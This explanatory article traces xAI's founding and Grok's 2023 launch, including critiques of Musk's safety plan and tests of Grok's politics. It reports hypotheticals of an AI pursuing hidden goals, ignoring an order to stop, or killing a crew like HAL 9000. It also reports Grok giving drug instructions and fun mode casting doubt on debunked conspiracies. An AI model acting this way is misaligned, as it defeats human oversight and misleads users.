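# xAI and Grok in 2023: the company's founding and the promise of an "anti-woke" chatbot

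## From TruthGPT to xAI: the founding and its stated mission, December 2022 to July 2023

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022. xAI's best-known product is the chatbot Grok, which it announced in November 2023 and which Musk promoted as less "woke" than its rivals. "Woke" originally meant alert to injustice; Musk and others use it as a pejorative for progressive views on race, gender and related matters. Within days of Grok's wider release that December, users on the political right complained that it leaned left as well, and Musk promised to make it neutral.

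That promise came from Musk's break with OpenAI and from an argument about human extinction that at first seems to have little to do with politics.

### Musk and OpenAI

Musk worried about AI killing people about ten years before he complained about its politics. His biographer Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, dates the worry to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. Hassabis told Musk that machines might surpass humans and decide to dispose of them. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. He then argued about the danger with Larry Page of Google, who thought machines overtaking people would simply be the next stage of evolution. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk wanted a counterweight, and in 2015 he and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that would publish its software for anyone to use.

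Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018. OpenAI attributed his departure to a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work, but later accounts suggest it was more of a struggle for control. Isaacson writes that Musk wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla and that the OpenAI team refused. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that Musk had offered to lead OpenAI and left after he was refused. OpenAI opened a for-profit arm in 2019 and took a large investment from Microsoft.

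OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Musk at first told Altman it was "scary good", as the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). His attacks began about two weeks later.

### How a chatbot gets its answers

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers can shape its answers at three points.

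The first is pretraining, in which the model learns from billions of sentences, many of them from the internet. It picks up grammar, facts and some of the biases in those sentences, as OpenAI acknowledged in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet reliably answer a question. The second is fine-tuning, in which human reviewers rate sample answers according to the company's guidelines, and the model generalises from those ratings to other questions. OpenAI likened the whole process to training a dog rather than to ordinary programming. The last is the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator can write and that the model receives before the user's message. The operator can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model.

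A political slant can enter at any of these points. The user sees only the finished answer and usually cannot tell whether the slant came from the internet, the reviewers or the operator's instructions. Each source requires a different fix, which matters for all of Musk's later promises.

### "Woke – in other words, lie"

In December 2022 Altman complained on Twitter that people were coaxing racist and sexist answers out of OpenAI's tools and then taking offence at them. Musk replied, in a post Prakash dates to December 16, that teaching an AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was a deadly danger. His reply is the shortest statement of the idea behind Grok. It equates expressing progressive views with saying what is false, though most people would distinguish the two.

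A case from February 2023 shows the problem with the equation. A Twitter user asked ChatGPT whether someone should utter a racial slur, with nobody around to hear it, if that would stop a bomb from killing people. ChatGPT answered that using a slur was morally unacceptable in any situation, and Musk commented, "Concerning." The answer is a bad moral judgment that many people on the left and right would find absurd, but calling it a lie requires a further argument, which Musk did not give.

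OpenAI published its position on February 16. It accepted that many complaints about biased or objectionable answers were valid and had exposed limitations. It also released part of its guidelines for reviewers, under which they "should not favor any political group", and described any biases that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features". It promised to give reviewers clearer instructions and let users customise more of ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI had therefore already committed itself on paper to the political neutrality that Musk would soon demand, and the dispute was over whether it had achieved this and whether it was trying to.

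A day later, on February 17, Musk wrote "What we need is TruthGPT", in a post that Fortune (2023) reprinted. The same day he called OpenAI a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Altman denied this, pointing out that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Musk also summoned Altman to Twitter that month and challenged him to explain how a nonprofit funded by donations could lawfully become a business. Isaacson describes Musk as resentful that he had founded and funded OpenAI but missed its success, so rivalry seems to have been among his motives from the start, along with principle.

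Musk announced his plan for TruthGPT in an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that aired on April 17. He said that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" and that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" whose aim would be to work out how the universe works. He suggested that this might be the best path to safety. Hypebeast's *Elon Musk Announces Plans to Launch "TruthGPT"* quotes his reasoning that such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". He added that people could hunt down every chimpanzee but have not done so.

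### The founding

Musk had incorporated the company in Nevada before the interview, on March 9, 2023, under the name X.AI, with himself as director and Jared Birchall, who ran his family office, as secretary. He set it up as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to more than its shareholders. The Decoder reports that the filing committed xAI to a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and that Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess that impact every year and to publish a report.

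In the same month, Musk signed an open letter that called on developers to pause the training of powerful AI models for six months. When xAI became public, Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member who had co-founded a competing AI startup, told Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, that he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone signing a pause while speeding up his own effort. Hoffman was a competitor, but the dates support his criticism. Musk defended himself in July by saying that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but did not think it realistic. He argued that AI was coming anyway, so he could be a spectator or a participant, and only a participant could influence the outcome.

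In its public announcement on July 12, xAI (2023) gave its goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe" and introduced a team of Musk and eleven researchers and engineers, all men, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Igor Babuschkin, whom Musk had recruited personally, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto had co-written the paper on Adam, a standard method for adjusting a neural network during training. Kyle Kosic had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI. xAI named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directed the Center for AI Safety, which had issued a warning about AI that spring, signed by the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind. xAI would be separate from Twitter's parent company but work closely with it and with Tesla.

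Nothing in the announcement concerned political bias. The political part of the mission came from Musk in person, and mostly in conversation.

Two days later the team introduced itself in a 90-minute audio talk on Twitter. Musk said that xAI was "definitely" in competition with OpenAI and Google, and that it would train its models on public tweets. *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* (Dang and Hu, 2023) also reported the plan to train on tweets. Kosic argued that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities", according to *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023). A transcript on Readwise records two less noticed remarks by Musk. He said that xAI was free of the pressures on Google and Microsoft because it was not listed on the stock market, so its AI could give true answers that would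 offend a lot of people. He also suggested that anyone who could prove they were human, perhaps for a ten-dollar fee, should have a vote in the company's future.

### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

Musk made the safety case in the July 14 talk and in another with two members of Congress on the evening of July 12. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* covers the earlier talk. Musk argued that superintelligent AI is coming and that somebody has to decide what it will aim at. He thought a moral code was a poor choice because someone must pick whose morality to use, and the machine might flip that morality into its opposite. He preferred an AI that aims to be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". Such a machine, he argued, would leave humanity alone because it would find a universe with humans much more interesting than one without,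 just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

The essayist Scott Alexander responded on July 17, 2023, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He liked the spirit of the plan and acknowledged that it might be only a first draft, but he thought it would fail and would be bad if it succeeded.

Even if Musk succeeded in building a curious AI, Alexander argued, it might not treat people well. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he observed, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious machine might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might study a happy society until it had nothing left to learn, then move on. It might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest, because that would take fewer resources than maintaining a civilisation. Being interesting protects people from neglect,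 but the danger here is what a curious machine might do to them. Musk's example of chimpanzees tends to support Alexander's argument, since humans have not exterminated them but have cut down their forests and used them in laboratories for decades.

The other objection is about method and would apply even if curiosity were the right goal. Developers steer an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, but many different goals can fit the same record of rewards. Alexander imagined an AI that earns its rewards by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune. Its developers might conclude that it is curious in the human sense, when its actual goal could be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which is easiest if the solar system is empty. No one in 2023, at xAI or anywhere else, knew how to rule this out. Alexander therefore preferred an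 AI that follows orders, for the practical reason that its owner can tell it to stop, while an AI with curiosity as its final goal might ignore the order.

Musk feared that an AI's morality could invert, which people who discuss language models call the Waluigi effect, after the evil double of Luigi in the Super Mario games. The idea is that training a model to be one thing also gives it everything it needs to be the opposite. Alexander found little evidence for it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when he tried to lead it into praising Hitler, it refused. Musk replied, in effect, that an AI that sticks to reality cannot flip, because physics has no opposite. That seems to confuse facts with motives. An AI could well know all of physics and still prefer moon rocks to people, and Alexander pointed out that if goals can flip at all, curiosity can flip too.

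### The HAL 9000 argument

Musk linked safety to politics by claiming that a "politically correct" AI is dangerous because its makers have taught it to lie. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Musk told the story on July 14, HAL had orders to take the crew to the monolith, a mysterious object in space, and was forbidden to tell them about it. HAL decided to satisfy both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies. Musk concluded that people should not "force the AI to lie."

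Training a powerful system to deceive the people who depend on it does sound like a bad idea, whatever the subject. But HAL knows the truth and conceals it, and ChatGPT would be in the same position only if fine-tuning covered up something true that the model had already learned. Musk assumed this when he spoke of training an AI "to not say what it actually thinks is true". Another speaker in the same talk gave a good argument against assuming it. A model that learns to predict the likeliest next word, the speaker said, gives answers that are popular and may be wrong; trained on the writing of an earlier age, it would have said that the sun orbits the earth. Without the "politically correct" fine-tuning, such a model would repeat the opinion of the internet, which may or may not be closer to the truth than the fine-tuned answer, depending on the question.

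It may not be closer to Musk's politics either. In April, the computer scientist Kathleen Carley described a view that most of ChatGPT's training text leaned left (Zahn, 2023, *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT.'*). If so, a rival trained on much the same internet text would start with a similar lean.

### Two promises in one word

"Truth-seeking" therefore carried a claim about safety, that an AI which pursues the truth will let humanity live, and a claim about politics, that such an AI will be free of ChatGPT's left-wing slant. Musk moved between the two as if they were one, but his instructions to his staff separated them. In April 2023, Isaacson writes, he set Babuschkin's team three goals: a tool to complete computer code; a chatbot to rival OpenAI's GPT series, with algorithms and training data that would ensure its political neutrality; and an artificial general intelligence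 (a system, not yet in existence, with abilities as broad as a person's) that would seek the truth and probably want to preserve humanity.

Neither claim implies the other, since an AI could answer political questions fairly and still dissect people out of curiosity, while a chatbot with a progressive bias could be harmless. Critics accepted different parts of Musk's argument. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, agreed with Musk in Zahn's article that unreliable AI is a safety risk, but thought it a mistake to tie truthfulness to political correctness: "You have to separate the truth from the politics". Alexander shared some of Musk's unease about companies building one culture's morality into their products, but rejected the idea that curiosity would make AI safe.

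Truth is also a different aim from neutrality, because a truthful chatbot sometimes has to tell one side that it is wrong instead of setting out the positions and declining to choose. Musk sensibly proposed that on matters of opinion, the AI could explain how people's answers depend on what they believe. But it is hard to decide which questions are matters of opinion. When a listener on July 14 cited the answer that there are more than two genders as an example of ChatGPT's falsehoods, Musk warned generally about political correctness and did not say whether he considered the question one of fact or of opinion.

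In April, Oren Etzioni, then a prominent AI researcher in Seattle, said of Musk, "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me'". His jibe was about a product nobody had built, but it does point to a gap. The xAI team spoke of checking facts against Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on Twitter, and of mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, but they named no test for political neutrality.

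### What became of the founding arrangements

xAI had dropped its benefit-corporation status by May 2024. In March 2025 it took over X Corp., the owner of the social network from which it had declared itself separate, and in February 2026 SpaceX acquired the combined business in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. The founding team was by then breaking up. "xAI was not built right first time around," Musk wrote the next month, in a post that Bloomberg quoted in *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). By March 28 the last of the eleven co-founders had reportedly gone, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

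The company also changed its name, first to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, after President Donald Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, in the largest stock-market debut to date. In 2023 Musk had expected the AI to speak freely because it would face no pressure from shareholders, but it now belongs to a listed company.

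## Grok's launch in November 2023: the Hitchhiker's Guide, fun mode and the pitch against "woke" rivals

xAI had a chatbot to show less than four months after its public debut. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), a post dated November 3, the company presented "an AI modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy". It would answer almost anything and, "far harder", suggest what questions to ask. Musk said that Friday that a select group would get access the next day, and the press took up the story on November 4, largely from his posts on X.

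xAI gave Grok "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and asked people who hate humour not to use it. The company claimed two advantages over other chatbots. Grok had live knowledge of the world through X, and it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". xAI also called it "a very early beta product" and the best it could do with two months of training. Only a limited number of people in the United States could try it, from a waiting list. Musk said that subscribers to X's Premium+ plan would get Grok later, for $16 a month, as Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*, reported.

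Grok got its live access through search tools, which let it use recent posts in its answers without new training. Rivals could not easily copy this, because Twitter had begun charging companies at least $42,000 a month for access to its data, and Musk had threatened in April to sue Microsoft for allegedly training AI on it. How useful the access was depended on the quality of the posts and how well the model interpreted them. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's newest scheme is an AI chatbot* points out a mistake in one of the first answers shown publicly, a gleeful account of the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction. The answer gave the length of the jury's deliberations as eight hours instead of five.

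### The name and the Guide

"Grok" is a verb from Robert Heinlein's 1961 science-fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. It is a Martian word with no exact English equivalent that roughly means to understand something deeply and intuitively. Programmers used it long before xAI did.

Grok's personality came from a different book, Douglas Adams's comic story *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began as a radio series in 1978 and later became a novel, a television series and a film. In the story, the Guide is an electronic handbook for hitchhikers in space, with "Don't Panic" on its cover and entries that are chatty, opinionated and often wrong. xAI's line about suggesting questions seems to allude to a part of the plot in which a giant computer spends millions of years working out the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. The computer answers 42,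 and the people waiting for it then realise that they never knew what the question was.

According to The American Spectator (2023), The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy profoundly influenced Musk during an existential crisis in his teens, so the choice to model Grok on it was probably sincere. The book also fits xAI's mission of understanding the universe. The guide in the book is an entertaining but unreliable encyclopedia, which makes it an odd model for a "maximum truth-seeking" AI, though xAI presumably had the entertainment in mind.

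### What was under the personality

The first Grok ran on a language model called Grok-1. After the July announcement, the team first trained a prototype, Grok-0, with 33 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. xAI reported that Grok-0 came close to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on standard tests while using half its training resources. The team completed Grok-1 after about four months of development in all, and made most of the gains in reasoning and coding in the last two.

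xAI published these scores for Grok-1, alongside those of the two OpenAI models that ChatGPT users knew:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 70.0% | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 48.1% | 63.2% | 67% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics in words) | 57.1% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 23.5% | 23.9% | 42.5% |
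| Hungarian national school exam in mathematics, May 2023 | 41% | 59% | 68% |

The Hungarian exam is the most informative row. The questions in the other tests were on the web, and xAI acknowledged that its model might have seen them in training. Hungary published the exam at the end of May, after xAI had collected its data. xAI gave every model the same prompt and graded the answers of Grok-1, Claude 2 and GPT-4 by hand. However, this was only one exam, and xAI was grading its own model. Overall, Grok-1 scored somewhat above GPT-3.5 and clearly below GPT-4. That was a quick result for a small new team, though models of 2026 far surpass all three.

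None of these tests concerned politics. xAI marked Grok's answers to a Hungarian mathematics exam, but it published no measure of how Grok handled contested political questions.

### Fun mode and regular mode

Early users could choose between two modes. Business Insider India described the answers in regular mode as matter-of-fact and those in fun mode as humorous and sarcastic. Fun mode was the default, according to Vice's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Pushing Misinformation and Legitimizing Conspiracies*.

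A single model can produce a difference like this. The system prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so a prompt describing a wisecracking guide with no patience for politeness makes wisecracks more likely. If the prompt describes a sober assistant, the same model will probably give a sober answer. An operator can therefore let the user switch between the two characters.

xAI did not publish its 2023 prompts, so it is unclear how much of fun mode came from instructions and how much from fine-tuning. The company was certainly working on prompts. In xAI's *Announcing PromptIDE* (2023), posted three days after the Grok announcement, it released a tool for writing and analysing them that it used "heavily" in developing Grok. There is also later evidence of the method. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* covers instructions for several of Grok's later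 characters that Grok's website had exposed, including one that begins by giving the model a "wild voice" and telling it, "You are a crazy conspiracist." That does not reveal the wording of fun mode, but it shows xAI using plain English to create a character.

Sam Altman made much the same point as a joke. OpenAI had just introduced a feature that let paying users create their own version of ChatGPT by describing what they wanted. Altman wrote that "GPTs can save a lot of effort" and posted screenshots in which he asked for a chatbot with "cringey boomer humor" and the tool replied that it had set one up, called Grok (Pringle, 2023, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are arguing over whose bot is better*).

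Altman's joke was fair about Grok's humour, which any competitor could imitate almost at once, but unfair to xAI's engineers. A sentence of instructions cannot train a language model, and Altman's version ran on a model that OpenAI had spent years developing. Musk replied with a post that he credited to Grok. It compared GPT-4's wit to "a screen door on a submarine" and claimed that OpenAI had banned humour "just like the many other subjects it censors".

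### Where the "anti-woke" label came from

xAI's announcement does not use the word "woke". The company wrote that AI tools should be "useful to people of all backgrounds and political views" and that it wanted to empower its users "subject to the law". Taken literally, this is close to OpenAI's guidelines for its reviewers.

Musk himself drew the contrast with "woke" rivals. On November 4 he wrote that Grok was "based & loves sarcasm", adding, "I have no idea who could have guided it this way." "Based" is internet slang that praises someone for saying what they think regardless of disapproval, and people on the right often use it as the opposite of "woke". Mollman put the post next to Musk's earlier claim that training an AI to be woke means training it to lie. Gizmodo's *Everybody say hi to Grok (or don’t)* went further, reporting that Musk had dubbed Grok the "anti-woke" alternative to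 more polite models. Musk had been attacking ChatGPT's politics for almost a year by then, so most readers would probably have understood the hint.

Musk and xAI pitched Grok to different customers. Grok could fulfill xAI's pitch by treating conservatives and progressives equally well. But someone who subscribed because Musk pitched it as "based" might reasonably have expected it to favor their views, or at least not to favor the other side's. The Week's *How Grok, Elon Musk's 'rebellious' AI bot, differs from the others* raised the possibility that customers would come to judge an AI partly by "how much they like the politics of the answer".

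### Tone, refusals and political answers

xAI's marketing conflated a rude tone, fewer refusals and different political answers. A developer can change any one of these without much effect on the others, and the examples that circulated in November show how independent they can be.

An employee of X asked Grok when it was appropriate to listen to Christmas music, and requested a vulgar answer. Grok replied "whenever the hell you want" and said that anyone who objected should do something painful with a candy cane. The tone differs from ChatGPT's usual manner, but other chatbots would be unlikely to refuse the question, and the answer is neither conservative nor progressive.

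Musk showcased Grok's response to a request for step-by-step instructions for making cocaine. Grok replied "Oh sure!" and pretended to fetch a recipe. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot* (2023), the four steps included getting a chemistry degree and setting up a "clandestine laboratory in a remote location". Grok then said it was "just kidding" and warned that making cocaine was illegal and dangerous. PC Gamer observed that nobody would learn to manufacture the drug from this. The response was a joking refusal that differed from a ChatGPT refusal mainly in being more fun to read.

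Musk then posted another screenshot, in which Grok did give detailed instructions. He said that Grok, if pushed, would tell users whatever they could find with a reasonable web search. That is a defensible difference in policy, but it has nothing to do with being "woke", because people across the political spectrum disagree about how much a chatbot should say about drugs.

Early evidence suggested that Grok's political answers were more conventional than its marketing implied. Vice's *Elon Musk’s ‘GrokAI’ Is Beating the Competition In Generating Cringe* examined conversations posted by early users, since Vice did not yet have access. In one, Ashley St. Clair, a writer for the conservative satire site the Babylon Bee, asked about Hillary Clinton's email scandal. Grok opened with "Alright, buckle up, buttercup" and then gave a conventional summary, noting that there was no evidence of intentional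 wrongdoing or criminal intent but that the scandal had probably affected the 2016 election. Other users got Grok to roast both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and to praise or insult the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau on demand. This suggests a chatbot with fewer limits on mockery, which either side could use. Because users choose which screenshots to post, these examples cannot establish how Grok usually answered, but they do show that it could combine a rude tone with ordinary political content.

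New York Magazine's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Bot Is Anti-Woke. What Does That Mean?* (2023) draws on an argument by Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, that "ChatGPT" is a fictional character that OpenAI designed and laid over its model. The essay argues that complaints about "woke AI" from Musk and others are largely about this character, who has the manner of a cheerful human-resources officer and declines to discuss anything heated. Grok is a rival character laid over a similar model. Changing the character probably wouldn't change the underlying model much, but relying on posts from X, which Musk had reshaped to his taste, could.

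The same essay argues that refusals often hide the model's weaknesses, whereas Musk treated them as hiding true but forbidden answers. For example, a model asked to represent people of various nationalities tends to produce stereotypes, and more absurd ones for countries less familiar to the Western public. Removing the refusal would then expose a gap in the training data. Some refusals surely did suppress accurate information, but the essay makes it hard to count every refusal as a lie.

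### When the tone changed the facts

Fun mode could change the substance of Grok's answers as well as their tone. When subscribers got Grok in December, Vice asked it whether Pizzagate was real. Pizzagate is the debunked conspiracy theory that politicians such as Hillary Clinton visited a child sex-trafficking ring hidden in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. Musk had shared memes about it the month before. In fun mode, Grok answered that it "depends on who you ask" and that the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle". In regular mode, it replied that multiple organisations had debunked the theory and that the police had found no evidence for it.

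The two modes also disagreed when Vice asked whether people in videos from Gaza were "crisis actors", performers pretending to be injured or grieving. Fun mode offered "some evidence" on each side and left the user to decide, while regular mode correctly said there was no evidence for the claim. Fun mode failed in the same way on both questions, though two questions are a small sample and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. Irreverence towards received opinion may be harmless in an answer about Christmas music, but on a settled question of fact it can easily lead a chatbot to cast doubt on things that are true.

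ChatGPT did not refuse the Pizzagate question either. It said flatly that the theory was not real and explained where it came from. A month earlier, when Pringle's magazine asked which topics it would decline to discuss, ChatGPT had included conspiracy theories. Chatbots' descriptions of their own rules are unreliable, so claims about what a rival "rejects" need to be tested with actual questions.

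Refusing was more justified when Vice asked for a timeline of the war in Gaza. Grok in regular mode listed a ceasefire on October 11 and an American peace plan on October 14, neither of which had happened. Fun mode cited a ceasefire "after 11 days of intense fighting", perhaps a confusion with the war of May 2021, which did end in a ceasefire after 11 days. ChatGPT was more truthful, replying that its information stopped in January 2022 and sending the user to reputable news sources. xAI had warned in its announcement that Grok could "still generate false or contradictory information" even with search tools, and live access to X evidently did not prevent this.

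### The reviews, and the end of fun mode

Most reviewers disliked the jokes. Vice's November article likened Grok to an insufferable forum poster stuck in 2011, but also described it as somewhat timid. When St. Clair asked how babies are made, Grok promised a treat but put an asterisk in the swear word. Elizabeth Lopatto reviewed Grok for The Verge in December, and Best of AI's *Why is Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot so unfunny* summarises her criticism that the humour relied on irreverence and shocking language and could not surprise the reader. She thought AI could be funny, but that Grok struggled to be both a comedian and a source of live information. She compared fun mode to Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete sentences with offensive phrases, though she never saw Grok turn its aggression on the user.

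The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, was kinder, writing that Grok "seems to have the promised sense of humor". New York Magazine mocked the jokes but thought the chatbot might succeed as a business, since people have built whole media careers on attacking "wokeness" in a tone their audience enjoys. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk Announces Humorous Grok AI Chatbot for X Premium+ Subscribers* suggested that the humour and the beta label may have been meant to deflect criticism of future blunders.

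xAI removed fun mode in December 2024, about a year after subscribers first got it. Musk had by then teased a cruder successor. TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an ‘Unhinged Mode’* (2025) describes an updated page of questions and answers on xAI's website, which promised responses "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like those of an amateur stand-up comic still learning the craft. TechCrunch thought that this might be Musk's attempt to deliver on Grok's original vision, but could not yet find the mode in Grok on X.

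## December 2023: complaints that Grok leaned left, and the first tests

Subscribers to X's Premium+ plan got Grok on Friday, December 8, 2023. David Rozado, an academic at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, was one of the first to question it systematically about politics. In a paper published that March, he had found ChatGPT's answers to political questions to be moderately left-leaning and socially libertarian.

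### The chart, and a promise the same day

That Friday Rozado posted a chart of Grok's result on the Political Compass, an online test of more than 60 questions. The test scores people from left to right on economic policy and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Grok scored as a left-leaning libertarian, close to ChatGPT and apparently a little further left, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023).

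Musk answered the same day. He thought the chart "exaggerates the situation", but wrote that "we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". In a second reply he called some of the test's questions "outright ridiculous" and listed several, including whether first-generation immigrants can never fully integrate, and whether what is good for the most successful corporations is always good for everyone.

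Musk had a point about the wording. "Never" and "always" make both statements hard for a careful person of any politics to accept, and the test presumably counts disagreement as a step away from the right, so a chatbot that avoids sweeping generalisations could pick up a fair number of left-wing points. But Musk did not name a test he would accept or say what "politically neutral" would look like, though he had promised to move Grok toward it and had rejected the only measurement anyone had made.

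xAI's engineers took the measurement more seriously. Rozado wrote that Igor Babuschkin had contacted him within minutes with questions about his method. Apparently at Babuschkin's suggestion, Rozado gave Grok the quiz again and asked it to explain its responses, which moved it towards the political centre. This detail comes from an article archived on News Sniffer that seems to be the work of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, so it deserves some caution. The same article reports that other quizzes labelled Grok an "establishment liberal", a "left-liberal" and a "progressive".

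Rozado agreed that the Political Compass chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes his overall verdict that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center". So Musk was probably right that the chart exaggerated Grok's lean, but Grok probably did lean left.

### Two weeks of complaints

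Meanwhile, subscribers were posting answers they disliked. One asked Grok whether trans women are real women and, when it answered "yes", complained that the chatbot "might need some tweaking". A widely followed account reposted the screenshot and asked whether "woke programmers" had captured Grok. Others were frustrated that it endorsed diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which Musk had dismissed as "propaganda". When a prominent anti-vaccine influencer asked why vaccines cause autism, Grok replied that they do not and that numerous studies had debunked the idea.

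The best-known complaint came on December 20 from Jordan Peterson, a socially conservative psychologist and YouTube personality. Peterson wrote that he had been using both Grok and ChatGPT as research assistants and found Grok "near as woke as the latter". Musk replied that the internet, which Grok had learned from, was "overrun with woke nonsense". He added, "Grok will get better. This is just the beta."

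The Washington Post checked the screenshots by asking Grok the disputed questions. Oremus reported in *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned* that Grok still gave the same answers about two weeks after Musk had promised immediate action.

### Values and facts

These complaints are about different things. Whether trans women are women depends largely on what the person asking means by "woman", and people who agree on the biology can still disagree about the answer. A bare "yes", like a bare "no", leaves out the explanation that Musk had proposed in July for matters of opinion, so the subscriber's complaint was reasonable by Musk's own standard.

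Diversity programmes raise questions of both fact and values. Researchers can study whether a given programme changes who gets hired, but whether the change is worth its downsides, or is fair to everyone who applied, is a value judgement. Endorsing the programmes outright, as a chatbot might, involves taking a position on both kinds of question.

The vaccine complaint was different because Grok was right. Vaccines do not cause autism. The influencer's question assumed that they do, and Grok corrected it, as a "truth-seeking" chatbot should. Shifting this answer towards the middle would have made it worse, as fun mode's answer on Pizzagate shows. Musk made no exception for cases like this when he promised neutrality or when he spoke to Peterson about "woke nonsense". If xAI had changed Grok in response to every complaint from the right, it would have made Grok less accurate.

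### Rozado's larger study

One questionnaire and a handful of screenshots were not enough to show how Grok leaned in general. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, including Grok. Rozado ran each test ten times on each chatbot between December 2023 and January 2024, for a total of 2,640 tests.

Rozado's program presented the Political Compass statement about corporations, for example, with a short neutral opening, the list of permitted answers (from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and a closing phrase that pressed the model to choose one. It picked the opening and closing at random from a prepared set so that no single wording could tilt the results. It asked every question in a new chat so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

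The chatbot's reply could be a single phrase or a short paragraph, and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, matched it to one of the permitted answers. Rozado checked 119 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 93% of them. If the chatbot refused or rambled, the program asked again, up to ten times, and left the question blank if that failed. Three of the tests do not allow blanks, so the program filled in a random answer on those. It did this only 105 times in 96,240 questions. Rozado then averaged the ten scores.

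The table below shows the averages for the 24 chatbots. The tests use different scales, so numbers in different rows cannot be compared.

| Test | Average or typical result |
|---|---|
| Political Compass | 3.69 points left on economics, 4.19 towards libertarian on social policy |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | 3.19 points left, no clear lean on authority |
| Political Coordinates Test | 11.43 points left, 22.47 towards libertarian |
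| Eysenck Political Test | 11.68 points towards social democracy, 35.61 towards "tender-minded" |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | Mostly "progressive" |
| Political Typology Quiz | Mostly left of centre |
| Ideologies Test | Less agreement with the hard right than with the other three ideologies |
| 8 Values Test | Closer to equality and progress than to markets and tradition |
| iSideWith, US edition | Closer to Democrats and Greens than to Republicans and Libertarians |
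| iSideWith, UK edition | Closer to Labour and the Liberal Democrats than to the Conservatives |
| Nolan Test | Mostly centrist |

The paper gives averages in its text and results for individual chatbots in its charts. Grok, too, came out left of centre, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* described as surprising given Musk's politics.

The Nolan Test's results differed from those of the other tests, and Rozado could not explain why. The Nolan Test and the World's Smallest Political Quiz both score economic and personal issues, but the first classified most of the chatbots as centrists and the second classified them as progressives. At least one of the two must set the boundaries between its categories in a questionable place.

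### The dispute over the tests

Some researchers think such questionnaires are the wrong way to measure a chatbot's politics. Paul Röttger and colleagues, who compared the Political Compass to a spinning arrow, objected that chatbots answer the same question differently when the wording changes, and that real users do not make them choose from a fixed list of answers. Rozado responds to this critique in his paper.

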